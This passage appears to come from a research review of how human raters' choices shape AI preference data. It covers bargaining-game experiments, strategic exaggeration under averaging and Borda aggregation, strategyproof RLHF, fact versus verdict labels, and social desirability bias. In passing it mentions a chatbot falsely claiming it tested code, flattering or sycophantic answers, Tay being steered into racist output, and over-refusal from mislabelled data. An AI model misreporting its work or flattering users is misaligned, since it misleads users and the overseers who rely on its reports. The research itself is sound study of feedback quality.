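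In the baseline group, the algorithm decided only for the dictator and her partner. A second group knew that the algorithm would also use their choices to decide for another pair in the future. This group was no more generous than the baseline group, and neither were dictators who would also receive half of what the algorithm gave the future dictator.

Dictators changed their choices only when they faced a risk themselves. In another group, each dictator had a 50% chance of receiving half of the future *receiver's* payoff instead of half of the future dictator's. These dictators chose the selfish option less often, and more often accepted a loss so that the pair as a whole would earn more. Self-interest alone gave them only a small reason to do this, because 90% of a dictator's expected earnings still came from the dictator's share. Klockmann and colleagues found the change too large for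 self-interest to explain, and suggest that uncertainty about their own position helped people see the situation from both sides.

These results conflict less with the ultimatum experiments than they seem to, because all of the dictators, including the baseline group, knew that they were training an algorithm. The comparison between groups therefore tests whether it matters who the algorithm will affect, whereas Treiman and colleagues' control group did not know about any training. When Treiman and colleagues compared two groups who both knew about training, they too found no clear difference between players who would face the AI themselves and players who were training it for strangers. Both teams' results are consistent with people changing their behavior because they are training an AI, but paying little attention to who it will affect unless they might lose out themselves.

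The dictator study was also small, with 30 to 34 dictators in each group. Klockmann and colleagues designed it to detect differences of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a weaker concern for future players. And the two games measure different kinds of fairness. A generous dictator gives money to someone, while a responder who rejects an offer takes money away from someone who has treated her badly, and punishing may be easier to enjoy than giving.

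### When exaggeration pays

The players in these games mostly seem to have followed a norm. Voting theorists assume a different kind of person, who knows how the votes will be combined and picks whichever vote brings the result closest to what she wants. A rater like this can sometimes get a result she prefers by rating dishonestly.

Suppose a developer asks raters how warm a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and uses the average. Six in ten raters want a fairly frank chatbot and would honestly say 4. The rest want a warm one and would honestly say 8.

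| Who exaggerates | Frank group says | Warm group says | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| The warm group | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Both groups | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |

The warm group moves the average closer to the 8 it wants by answering 10. The frank group, which is larger, can respond by answering 0, which brings the average to exactly the 4 it wants. Neither group can then do better by changing its answer. The raters appear at opposite ends of the scale in the developer's data, although their real views are four points apart.

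A rater who compares two answers can't give an extreme score, but she can exaggerate by choosing one kind of answer more consistently than she really prefers it. Suppose the frank group supplies 60% of the labels and the warm group supplies the rest. When both choose honestly, the frank group picks the warmer of two answers 40% of the time and the warm group picks it 70% of the time. The warmer answer gets 52% of the labels, and the Bradley–Terry reward gap is 0.08. If the warm group picks it every time, its share rises to 64% and the gap to 0.58. Paying raters for self-consistency would reward this exaggeration, as it rewards any fixed habit of choosing.

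A rater can also hurt a rival answer by ranking it below a bad one. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that when a developer pools labels from people with different preferences, the reward model in effect ranks answers by *Borda count*. This voting rule gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks it above another answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of work on voting and machine learning, points out that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

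Suppose five raters rank three answers, one frank, one warm and one useless. Three raters rank them in that order, and two prefer warm, then frank, then useless. The frank answer gets 8 points, the warm one 7 and the useless one 0. If the two raters who prefer the warm answer falsely rank the useless answer above the frank one, the frank answer falls to 6 points and the warm one wins with 7. The useless answer rises to 2 points, so the reward model also learns that useless answers aren't so bad. This trick is riskier than always choosing the warmer answer, because the lying raters have to get an easy comparison wrong, and that comparison might be a golden question.

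A single rater on a large project has little reason to exaggerate. If one of 1,000 raters gives a 10 instead of an 8, the average rises by 0.002. Exaggerating has more effect when there are few raters, or when many of them want the same result. Treiman and colleagues describe Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations there. Users set out to make it racist and sexist, and Microsoft had to shut it down within 16 hours.

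### What it costs to make honesty pay

A training method is *strategyproof* if a rater can never get a model she likes better by labelling dishonestly, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out how much a developer would have to give up for this guarantee. They assume that each of *k* raters gives a weight to each feature of an answer, such as frankness or length, and that a dishonest rater labels as if her weights were different. The developer wants the model that raters like best on average.

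Two existing methods for training on raters who disagree are not strategyproof. One maximizes a cautious estimate of average satisfaction, and the other tries to satisfy the least satisfied rater. With the first method, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad.

The proof uses a feature that nobody cares about. In an invented example, three raters each give features a weight from −1 to 1. Two raters value frankness at 1 and the third values it at −1, so the average weight is 1/3. None of them cares about bullet points. The model can give a frank answer without bullet points or a flattering answer with two sets of them. If everyone is honest, the frank answer scores 1/3 and the flattering one scores 0. The third rater can't put her weight on frankness below −1, so she labels as if her weight on bullet points were 1. This raises the average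 weight on bullet points to 1/3 and the flattering answer's score to 2/3, so the model gives the flattering answer, which she prefers.

Preventing all such tricks can greatly reduce raters' average satisfaction with the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the average satisfaction that the best model would give. With ten raters that is a tenth, and collecting more labels doesn't raise this limit.

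The proof treats training as an election. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a voting rule that never rewards dishonesty must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. If the training method follows one rater, the other nine may want the opposite, and if it considers only two answers, everyone may dislike both.

These are worst cases, and a real project is unlikely to be that bad. Raters agree about many things, such as whether an answer is in the right language, so a model trained to please one sensible rater would please most of the others fairly well. According to the theorem, no method can be completely safe from manipulation and also produce a model close to the best possible one in every situation. A developer can still do well on both counts in the situations that arise in practice, and Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a way to do it.

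Their method estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median for each feature, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. In the bullet-point example, the medians are 1 for frankness and 0 for bullet points, so the frank answer wins and the lie has no effect. In the warmth example, the median would have been 4 whatever the warm group said. Both sides also reached 4 by exaggerating, but under the median the data would show their real views. The warm group would still get nothing for its honesty, which is a drawback if the developer wanted a compromise.

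The guarantee depends on the model being able to vary each feature independently. If bullet points always come with flattery, a rater may still gain by lying about bullet points, for instance when the other raters are evenly split on them and her answer decides the median. Many features of written answers occur together. A more detailed answer is usually longer, and one that corrects the user's mistake is rarely the most flattering.

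Even with independent features, the method is only approximately strategyproof. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where *n* is the number of pairs she labels, so quadrupling her labels halves it. The limit on how far the model can fall short of the best one includes a term proportional to $k/\sqrt{n}$, where *k* is the number of raters. Doubling the number of raters without increasing that term therefore requires four times as many labels from each, or eight times as many in total. The method also requires a record of which rater gave which label, which public datasets often lack.

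Paying raters is another way to discourage dishonesty. Some researchers have adapted auction rules that charge each participant for the effect of their choice on everyone else, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real settings. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests voting rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda count, such as those that pick the answer that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, if such an answer exists. The survey also suggests explicitly modelling the differences between raters, so that a manipulator can't exploit the average, and asking raters for more than a simple choice.

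### From offers of money to labels for text

These theorems hold however often raters exaggerate, but the experiments suggest that calculated exaggeration may be uncommon. Players who trained an AI responder did not use the dishonest strategy, even though it would have paid them twice. Strategic raters also need to know how the developer combines their labels, and few contractors know this. Even the contractor who told 404 Media about sabotaging ratings doubted that it made much difference.

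The ultimatum game results show that people choose differently when they believe they are training an AI, and that they will give up a little money to do so. It isn't known whether the same holds for preference labels, since none of the players compared two pieces of text. Raters give up no money by picking the answer they think a model should learn from, so they should try to steer the model more often than the players did. But nearly everyone recognizes an offer of $1 out of $10 as unfair, while few pairs of chatbot answers raise such a clear question of right and wrong. Larger stakes could also weaken the effect. Responders accept unfair offers more often when more money is involved, and a contractor who risks her job by disagreeing with a reviewer has far more to lose than 15 cents.

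Contractors differ from the control group, too, because they already know that their work is related to AI. A developer can change only what contractors believe about how that work will be used. Extrapolating from the dictator game, which was about money, is a guess, but it suggests that telling raters that a medical chatbot will serve strangers might have little effect, while reminding them that they could be its patients might have more.

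Treiman and colleagues describe the changed choices as a problem for developers who want an unbiased picture of human preferences. That is right if the aim is to predict what people will accept when they bargain, but if the aim is an AI that makes fair offers, the players who believed they were training it may have given better data. An experiment could test whether the effect carries over to chatbots by giving raters identical pairs of answers and telling a random half that their choices would train a chatbot, and the other half that they were for a survey of public taste. If it does, the first group should choose the flattering answer less often, and a developer trying to make a chatbot less sycophantic would have good reason to prefer their labels.

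## The same label given as a fact or as a verdict

People can also label the same item differently depending on whether they are asked to describe it or judge it, even when nobody mentions training an AI. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) asked some people whether an item had certain features, and others whether the same item broke a rule against those features. People found fewer violations when asked for the verdict directly, although the two questions logically have the same answer.

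### Dress codes, school meals and dogs

The researchers wrote four rules modelled on real policies. An item broke a rule if it had any one of three features.

| Rule | Forbidden features | Extra violations in the fact group |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code for an office or school | High skin exposure; text or pictures; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15–20 points |
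| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive | 15–20 points |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, gender and the like; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

Each rule came with 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20people labelled each item under each kind of question. The labels came from 3,373 workers on Mechanical Turk, and nobody answered both kinds of question about the same rule. The fact group answered yes or no for each feature without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the rule, counting a single yes as a violation. The verdict group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified the decision.

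On some items, the groups differed by more than these averages. The gap between them was larger than chance would explain for 37.8% of the meals and 3.5% of the comments. Among meals on which members of the fact group disagreed with each other, the figure was 63%. Balagopalan and colleagues chose items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, so a random sample of meals would probably show a smaller gap.

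They then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's verdicts on other items. The classifiers trained on facts reported more false violations. Training on facts reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20 to 40% random noise to the labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. On the comments, switching a small model from facts to verdicts improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model trained on facts improved it by only 2.1%. Results on the comments varied considerably between models, however.

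The test favoured the models trained on verdicts, because it used verdicts as the right answers. Balagopalan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that such systems are meant to reproduce the decisions people would make. If they are right, collecting additional factual labels won't help, because the errors are mostly in the same direction.

A developer could easily make the same mistake with a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot's policy forbids personal medical advice. The developer could ask raters whether each answer mentions a drug dose, then reject every answer that does. Raters who read the policy and judged whether each answer broke it might accept one that only repeats the dose printed on a packet. A model trained on the drug-dose labels would refuse more requests than the raters think it should.

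### Why people hold back

Balagopalan and colleagues found that people giving a verdict tended to let close cases pass. They suggest that the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Wrongly calling a skirt short only misdescribes it, but wrongly calling it a violation could get someone into trouble. A labeller who wants to keep the expected harm from mistakes low should report a violation only when

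$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{missed}}}$$

where *p* is how likely she thinks it is that the forbidden feature is present, $c_{\text{false}}$ is the harm from a false accusation, and $c_{\text{missed}}$ is the harm from missing a real violation. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false accusation is twice as bad, it rises to 67%. A skirt that she thinks has a 60% chance of counting as short is then "short" when she describes it, but acceptable when she judges it.

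This explains the direction of the gap better than its size. Applying a dress code or comment policy means judging people, while a verdict against a plate of food hurts hardly anyone, yet the gap was larger for meals. The four settings also differ in how vague their features are, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it is consistent with another explanation, that people think about what a rule is for. Pasta with a few peas has less than a full serving of vegetables, but someone deciding whether it is unfit for a school may ask whether it would harm a child.

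Some of the gap could also come from combining three answers. If people wrongly say yes to each feature 5% of the time, then 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of harmless items will be counted as breaking the rule. This can't be the whole explanation, because the verdict group was less likely to mark 11 of the 12 features individually. But people in that group had usually just given their verdict and may have adjusted the features to match. Balagopalan and colleagues checked a smaller sample and found that verdicts did not clearly change when people marked the features first. Nor did they change when people were asked whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke the rule.

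A rater who judges a chatbot's answer isn't accusing anyone, and a mistake, if it hurts anyone, will probably hurt a future user. She may think it worse to pass a dangerous answer than to reject a harmless one. If she thinks it four times as bad, her threshold for rejecting an answer falls to a 20% chance that it is dangerous, and her verdicts become stricter than her descriptions. The gap could therefore reverse for safety labels, depending on how raters think the labels will be used.

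Leniency should matter less when a rater chooses between two answers, because she has to reject one. If she is equally lenient toward both, the difference between their Bradley–Terry scores stays the same. But leniency still helps a doubtful answer when the other is clearly acceptable.

### What raters know about the purpose

In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) take these results as evidence that people label differently when they know how their labels will be used. A third group in the experiment makes this less certain. These people answered the factual questions but also read what the features were for, such as deciding whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". Their labels still differed from the verdicts on all four rules, but on meals and dogs they did not clearly differ on average from the labels of people who had read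 no explanation. So asking for a verdict made more difference than mentioning the aim, at least when the aim was a phrase in the instructions that a hurried worker could skip.

Workers often say that knowing the purpose would help. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed Mechanical Turk workers and kept about 150 usable responses. Many workers said they found sentiment and other subjective ratings confusing. When asked what would have helped with questions where they weren't sure of the best answer, 69.1% chose the purpose of the question, 50.0% chose context, and 34.9% chose the platform that would use the labels.

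These figures are weaker evidence of interest in downstream use than the 69.1% suggests. Workers could tick as many options as they liked from a short list, and "purpose of question" could just mean what the question was trying to find out. Only about a third chose the platform, the option closest to downstream use. Workers were also asked what would have helped them answer, and a worker who fears rejection may want to know the purpose to work out which answer the employer will accept.

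Without that information, workers guess. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) reports that workers tend to assume the employer knows best and settle unclear cases by imagining the employer's view, often with little idea of the goal. Raters with the same taste will disagree if they imagine different goals, and if they imagine the same wrong goal, their labels will agree and the developer will have no sign of the problem.

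Telling people the purpose of a task can also persuade them to do more of it. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk to mark cells in medical images. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. One group watched a video that thanked them and explained that they were marking tumour cells to help researchers. A second group heard only that they were marking "objects of interest". A third group heard this too, but was also warned that their work would be thrown away. Everyone earned 10 cents for the first image and a cent less for each one after, down to a minimum of 2 cents.

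| What workers heard | Marked at least one image | Marked five or more | Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | Average hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They were helping to find tumour cells | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% | $1.34 |
| Nothing about the purpose | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% | $1.41 |
| Their work would be thrown away | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% | $1.49 |

The tumour explanation increased how much work people did but had no clear effect on its quality. When Chandler and Kapelner compared individual images rather than each worker's average, the gain in accuracy was less than one percentage point. Telling people that their work would be thrown away reduced accuracy by about 7 points but did not clearly reduce how much they did.

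The lower accuracy of workers whose labels would be thrown away may have less to do with meaning than with checking, since they had no reason to click carefully if no one would look at the images. In a survey afterwards, they rated the task about as meaningful as workers who were given no purpose did. The tumour group was thanked as well as told a purpose, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Only workers who finished an image had an accuracy score, so the results may understate the effect if the least careful workers left.

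The extra work alone could tilt a preference dataset. Among people who marked at least one image, those in the tumour group marked an average of 7.1, and those in the group without a purpose marked 6.1. Suppose half the raters on a chatbot project dislike flattery, and they increase their output by the same proportion when the developer announces that the labels will make the chatbot less flattering. They would then supply 54% of the labels without changing any of their choices. A limit on how many pairs each person can label would prevent this.

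### What raters believe about the model

A rater who knows the purpose may still be wrong about what the model can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that people's beliefs about a model's abilities affect which behaviour they prefer. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who watches it drive the cliff road perfectly should still prefer the inland road if she expects the trained car to drive clumsily.

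Standard models of preference leave this out. Some assume that people judge only what happened in the clip they watched, and others assume that people judge each action as if the agent, here the car, will behave perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues instead assume that people judge each action by how they expect the agent to behave:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\,G_{\text{belief}}(A) - G_{\text{belief}}(B)\,]\big)$$

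This is the Bradley–Terry formula with rewards replaced by *G*. *G* adds up how much better each action in a clip is than what the rater expects the agent to do on average. The number α measures how reliably the rater picks the clip she thinks is better.

In a simplified version of the choice, the safe road is worth 0, and the risky road leads to a fork where one turn is worth +10 and the other −10. If the rater expects the agent to take the correct turn 80% of the time, the risky road is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 to her, so she prefers it. If the trained agent takes the correct turn only 40% of the time, the risky road is worth −2, and her preference has made the agent worse. If she instead underestimated the agent, she would teach it to avoid a road it could handle.

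Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on this damage. If the rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, the agent loses at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. If γ is 0.9, an error of 1 can cost up to 10, because one bad choice can recur at many later steps. The proof assumes that raters never slip and that the agent follows every preference exactly.

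They also ran a simulation in which an agent crossed a grid with cliffs, making some of its moves at random. Simulated raters usually trained the agent better when they knew how often it moved at random. When half of its moves were random, raters who knew this trained it to an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for raters who expected perfect control. But when only a tenth were random, the raters who expected perfect control trained it to 3.1, compared with 1.5 for those who knew.

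To test the idea on people, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants on Prolific and showed them pairs of clips from a driving simulator. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, and both obeyed the law. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. All three groups read that their choices would help improve a self-driving car.

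People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving did. The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash has the stronger preference for cautious driving about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The group that saw neither video did not clearly differ from either of the others.

After quality checks and some random removals to make the groups equal, the analysis covered 138 people and used only the answers they were extremely confident about. The videos may have affected confidence as well as preference, so excluding the less confident answers could have changed the result. Seeing a crash may also make people more cautious by reminding them of danger, whatever they think of this particular car. Showing one group a crash by a different car would separate this general caution from a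 changed opinion of the car.

A similar belief could affect ratings of text. Suppose one answer gives the correct dose of a drug and another tells the user to ask a pharmacist. A rater who trusts the chatbot may choose the first answer. A rater who thinks it usually guesses may choose the second, because she doesn't want to encourage it to give doses. The two raters could agree about everything in both answers and still choose differently, and the developer would see only a disagreement about which answer is better.

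Raters can also be wrong about what the model has already done. A chatbot might write that it has tested some code when it hasn't, and a rater who believes this will reward it for testing. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes estimating what the rater believed had happened and treating her feedback as a judgment of that behaviour. The developer would then learn that she values tested code and would not reward the false statement. So far the proposal rests on theory and toy examples, and a developer would need some way to find out what raters believed.

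Expectations also affect how highly people rate a model overall. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six language models to use for three tasks, including writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. Beforehand, each person read a page that described the model accurately, as a better one, or as a worse one. Before using the model, people who expected a better one rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, and those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.8. The gap narrowed after they used the model but did not close. The quality of their finished work depended on which model they used, but did not clearly depend on the description.

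This second effect is easier to remove from preference data. If both answers come from the same unnamed model, a high opinion of the model raises the annotator's view of both equally, so it does not affect the choice between them. The effect that Dandekar and colleagues describe remains, because a belief about the model's ability favours either the bolder answer or the more cautious one.

### Whether to tell raters what their labels are for

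No published experiment appears to have given raters different purposes for their ratings while they compared the same texts. Morabito and colleagues varied a model's claimed ability, not the stated use of the ratings. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a small check in which three people compared 150 pairs of answers after reading that the researchers would use their labels only in aggregate for research reporting. All three read the same statement, so the check can't show whether it affected them. The argument over disclosure therefore depends on evidence from other tasks.

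The practical case for disclosure is that a label should fit its use. Balagopalan and colleagues advise developers to ask for verdicts when they want verdicts, and to publish the wording of the question so that others don't use the labels for something else. Huang and colleagues recommend explaining the purpose of subjective tasks, including the intended use of the results. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a system's known limits, but warn that some raters may not understand the information.

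There is also an ethical argument, made by Díaz and colleagues, that workers need enough information to decide whether to accept a task, especially if it might upset them or collects personal details. Someone who objects to helping build a particular product can then turn the work down. The secrecy about clients that experts described makes this choice impossible.

The argument against disclosure is that raters who know the goal may fit their choices to it, as the players who believed they were training an AI may have done. A rater may choose the answer that seems responsible over the one she would enjoy as a user, and she can more easily steer the model on purpose.

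But withholding the purpose doesn't produce neutral labels, because raters guess at it and the developer can't see their guesses. To exaggerate effectively, a rater would also need to know how the developer combines the labels, and she could know the purpose without knowing this.

A developer can therefore tell raters who will use the chatbot, what it is supposed to do well, and whether a label will train it, test it or enforce a rule, without revealing the formula or which questions are checks. If the aim is to predict users' tastes, the developer can say so in the instructions and ask each rater for the answer she would want herself. Díaz and colleagues describe a similar approach in an invented example about offensive tweets, in which the developer explains the goal but also tells raters that people will disagree and that it wants each person's own judgement. They concede that some workers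 will still give the answer they think the developer wants.

Giving random groups of raters different statements of purpose, as in the chatbot experiment suggested after the bargaining games, would be an inexpensive way to measure the effect of disclosure. If each person labelled one pair, about 1,600 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the flattering answer's share from 45% to 50%. A rise of that size would turn a preference for the plainer answer into a tie.

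## Raters who know they may be watched

Raters may wonder who will see their labels, and this can change their choices even when it doesn't affect their pay. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, recruited 220 US residents on Prolific to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. After each choice, participants saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time. If it differed from their answer, they could switch to it. They earned $7, plus a $5 bonus if their final answer was right in one randomly chosen round.

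Every participant had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won the bonus. Almog told a random half of them that the researcher on the call would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare that rate with the average. The review had no effect on the bonus.

| | Call about the bonus only | Call also reviews AI use |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 46.8% | 47.3% |
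| Switched to the AI's answer, all rounds | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed with them | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Final answers correct | 80.9% | 78.2% |

People lost about six correct answers for every ten recommendations they passed up because of the review. This cost each of them about 14 cents in expected bonus. The players who turned down unfair offers when they thought they were training an AI gave up money in a similar way. In the group facing a review, 42 people said the call made them uncomfortable, compared with 27 in the other group.

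The sample was small, so the true drop in switching could be anywhere from less than one point to almost nine. Almog recruited only people willing to appear on camera, who may mind being watched less than most people do. The review also showed people that the researcher cared about their AI use, and some may have guessed that he wanted less of it. In an exploratory analysis, the whole effect came from non-white participants, but there were only about 40 of them in each group.

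### When looking good also pays

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) gave the same task to 450 freelancers as a real job on Upwork, a marketplace for remote work. They earned a flat $10 and could be invited back at double the pay, depending partly on a score from a human-resources specialist. A third of them were told that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, and the rest that the specialist would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer. They all knew that the specialist had been told to score them on how accurate they were likely to be at the same task next time.

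Workers whose AI use was visible switched in 26.2% of rounds and were 76.4% accurate, compared with 30.5% and 79.1% for the other workers. Half of those whose AI use was visible also heard that Almog had assured the specialist of their good track record, but this made no difference. Some said afterwards that the assurance had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

These workers may have feared for their income as well as their image. They were right to expect a penalty, at least from one another, because when Almog rehired some of them and paid them to predict which colleagues would do best, they marked a colleague down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer. Almog also concludes that workers feared seeming unsure of their own judgement, because more of them asked for public feedback praising their confidence in it when the feedback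 would mention their AI use. But the instructions had just reminded them that heavy AI use might worry employers, which probably increased the effect.

Both experiments tested judgements with a right answer, so they are indirect evidence about preference rating. If a rating tool suggested a label, raters under review might reject good suggestions to seem independent. On the OpenAI projects that forbid chatbots, however, the client wants raters to rely less on AI.

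Almog describes the worker's decision as a threshold. Someone who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer when her confidence in her own, *p*, is below the AI's accuracy, κ. If she expects a penalty for switching, equivalent to λ in accuracy, she switches only when *p* < κ − λ. With κ at 0.85 and λ at 0.10, a worker who is 80% sure keeps her answer, although the AI's is more likely to be right.

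A similar penalty could apply to a preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the Bradley–Terry formula with rewards that depend on the rater's state while working, and being watched could be one such state. If A is a flattering answer, B is a plainer one, and choosing A looks bad, the formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B \mid \text{watched}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B - \lambda)$$

where λ is now on the same scale as the rewards. In the earlier example, 45% of careful raters prefer the flattering answer, a reward gap of −0.20. With λ at 0.3, only 38% would choose it while watched. The developer would then underestimate how much people enjoy flattery, though the resulting chatbot might give better advice.

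### How to detect answers meant to look good

Survey researchers have several ways to measure social desirability bias, and a developer could adapt each of them to preference labels.

The Marlowe–Crowne scale of 1960 is a questionnaire designed to identify people who claim too many virtues. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) gives an example of its statements, "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Few people can honestly agree with many statements like this. A developer could give the scale to raters and check whether high scorers choose frank answers unusually often. But some people do admit their mistakes, and others sincerely overrate themselves, so a high score doesn't prove that someone is deliberately trying to look good.

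In the 1950s, the psychologist Allen Edwards compared how desirable a trait seems with how often people claim to have it. For preference labels, a separate group could judge which of two choices would make a rater look better. The raters' own choices will often match that judgement even without bias, because choosing a good answer usually makes a rater look good. A closer match when raters think someone is watching would be a sign of bias.

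This requires the second method, which compares private answers with observed ones. The developer tells a random half of the raters that nobody can trace their labels to them, and the other half that a reviewer will read every label. If raters choose the flattering answer 45% of the time in private and 38% of the time under observation, λ is about 0.3.

Privacy may also make raters careless, since nobody will catch them, and random clicking could raise 38% to 45%. But 58% of raters would have to click at random, and an answer that got 70% on an ordinary pair would then fall to about 58%. If ordinary pairs barely change, carelessness can't explain the rise.

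Watching people more closely may reduce careless answers but increase socially desirable ones. Clifford and Jerit (2015), in *Do Attempts to Improve Respondent Attention Increase Social Desirability Bias?*, tested four kinds of warning in an online survey. Three made people more engaged, but there was some evidence that warnings also increased socially desirable answers. Warning raters about golden questions could have the same two effects. That could make the preference data worse, because a shared wish to look rigorous does more lasting damage than random errors.

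The third method is the list experiment, which Sehgal and colleagues used to keep Prolific workers' individual answers about ChatGPT hidden. Suppose a survey shows people four harmless statements and asks how many are true of them. A random half also see a fifth: "I like it when a chatbot praises my work, even if the work is poor." If the average count is 1.9 with four statements and 2.3 with five, then

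$$2.3 - 1.9 = 0.4$$

so an estimated 40% of people agree with the added statement. If only 25% say so when asked directly, about 15 in every 100 people are hiding it.

*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) explains that a list experiment works only if the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others and if they report the total honestly. Someone who agrees with all five reveals that she agrees with the extra one, so researchers usually mix statements that most people accept with some that most people reject. Asking for a count doesn't seem to inflate the result by itself, since earlier research cited in *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) found that list experiments raise estimates for stigmatized views but not for innocuous behaviour.

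The privacy makes the estimate much less precise. If counts typically vary by about one statement from person to person, a list experiment with 500 people in each half would give a range of 28% to 52% for the true share. Asking 500 people directly would give a margin of about four points, and matching that with a list experiment would take more than 10,000 people. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) also warns that list experiments often fail and that they measure only groups, not individuals.

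A developer could apply the method to labels by replacing the statements with pairs of answers. Raters would read four ordinary pairs and report only how many times they preferred the answer marked 1. A random half would also read a fifth pair, in which answer 1 is the flattering one. If the average again rose by 0.4 while only 25% of ordinary labels favoured that answer, the implied λ would be about 0.7. The developer would learn how far the labels are off, but could not replace them with these counts, because a reward model trains on individual choices.

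No published study appears to have used any of these methods on chatbot preference labels. *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries* (2020) proposed an indirect way to measure crowdworkers' prejudices but had not yet tested it. In *Social desirability bias and self-reports of motivation*, Antin and Shaw (2012) ran a list experiment on why people work on Mechanical Turk and found different patterns of socially desirable answers in the United States and India. Surveys that ask raters about their motives may therefore be biased too, which is a reason to prefer evidence from their behavior.

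### What people ask for and what they score highly

If raters say they want one thing but reward another, they may be trying to look good. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) lets readers compare the two. In late 2023, 1,500 crowdworkers, paid £9 an hour, filled in a survey about what they wanted from a chatbot. They then talked to several models and scored the answers from 1 to 100.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 29,347 of these scores from 1,396 people in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026). They compared only answers to the same prompt, so a person who scores everything highly could not distort the result. They chose a feature of the text to represent each quality in the survey, and also measured features the survey had not mentioned. The table shows how many points an answer gained when it had one standard deviation more of a feature, with the other features held equal.

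| Quality in the survey | Average importance (0–100) | Feature of the text | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | Similarity to the prompt | +3.7 |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | Few defects, such as cut-off text | +1.6 |
| Safe | 80.5 | Warnings and caveats | +0.1 |
| Not asked | | Length | +5.6 |
| Not asked | | Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Not asked | | Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.1 |

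People said that safety mattered a great deal, yet they gave almost no extra points for warnings. They may still have cared about safety, because they did not see answers with more warnings as safer. Their ratings therefore don't show that they only wanted to seem responsible.

Chen and colleagues found that most of their text features only weakly matched people's stated priorities. On average, people who gave a quality high priority gave barely more weight to the feature that represented it. Other participants' ratings were a better measure. People who prioritized a quality gave relatively higher scores to models that others had rated strong on it, and this link was more than ten times as large (0.93 points compared with 0.08). So people's stated priorities do predict something about their scores, and a weak match with word counts is poor evidence of insincerity.

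People were also fairly open about length, the feature with the largest effect. In written comments, at least 24% asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations. If people secretly liked long answers while claiming to want short ones, this relationship should have been weaker or reversed.

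The survey also included an open question about how the model should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that the replies averaged 40 words and treats them as whatever was top of mind. Someone who doesn't mention flattery may not have thought of it. Some of the gap between what people said they wanted and how they scored responses could also come from inconsistent ratings, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in PRISM in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

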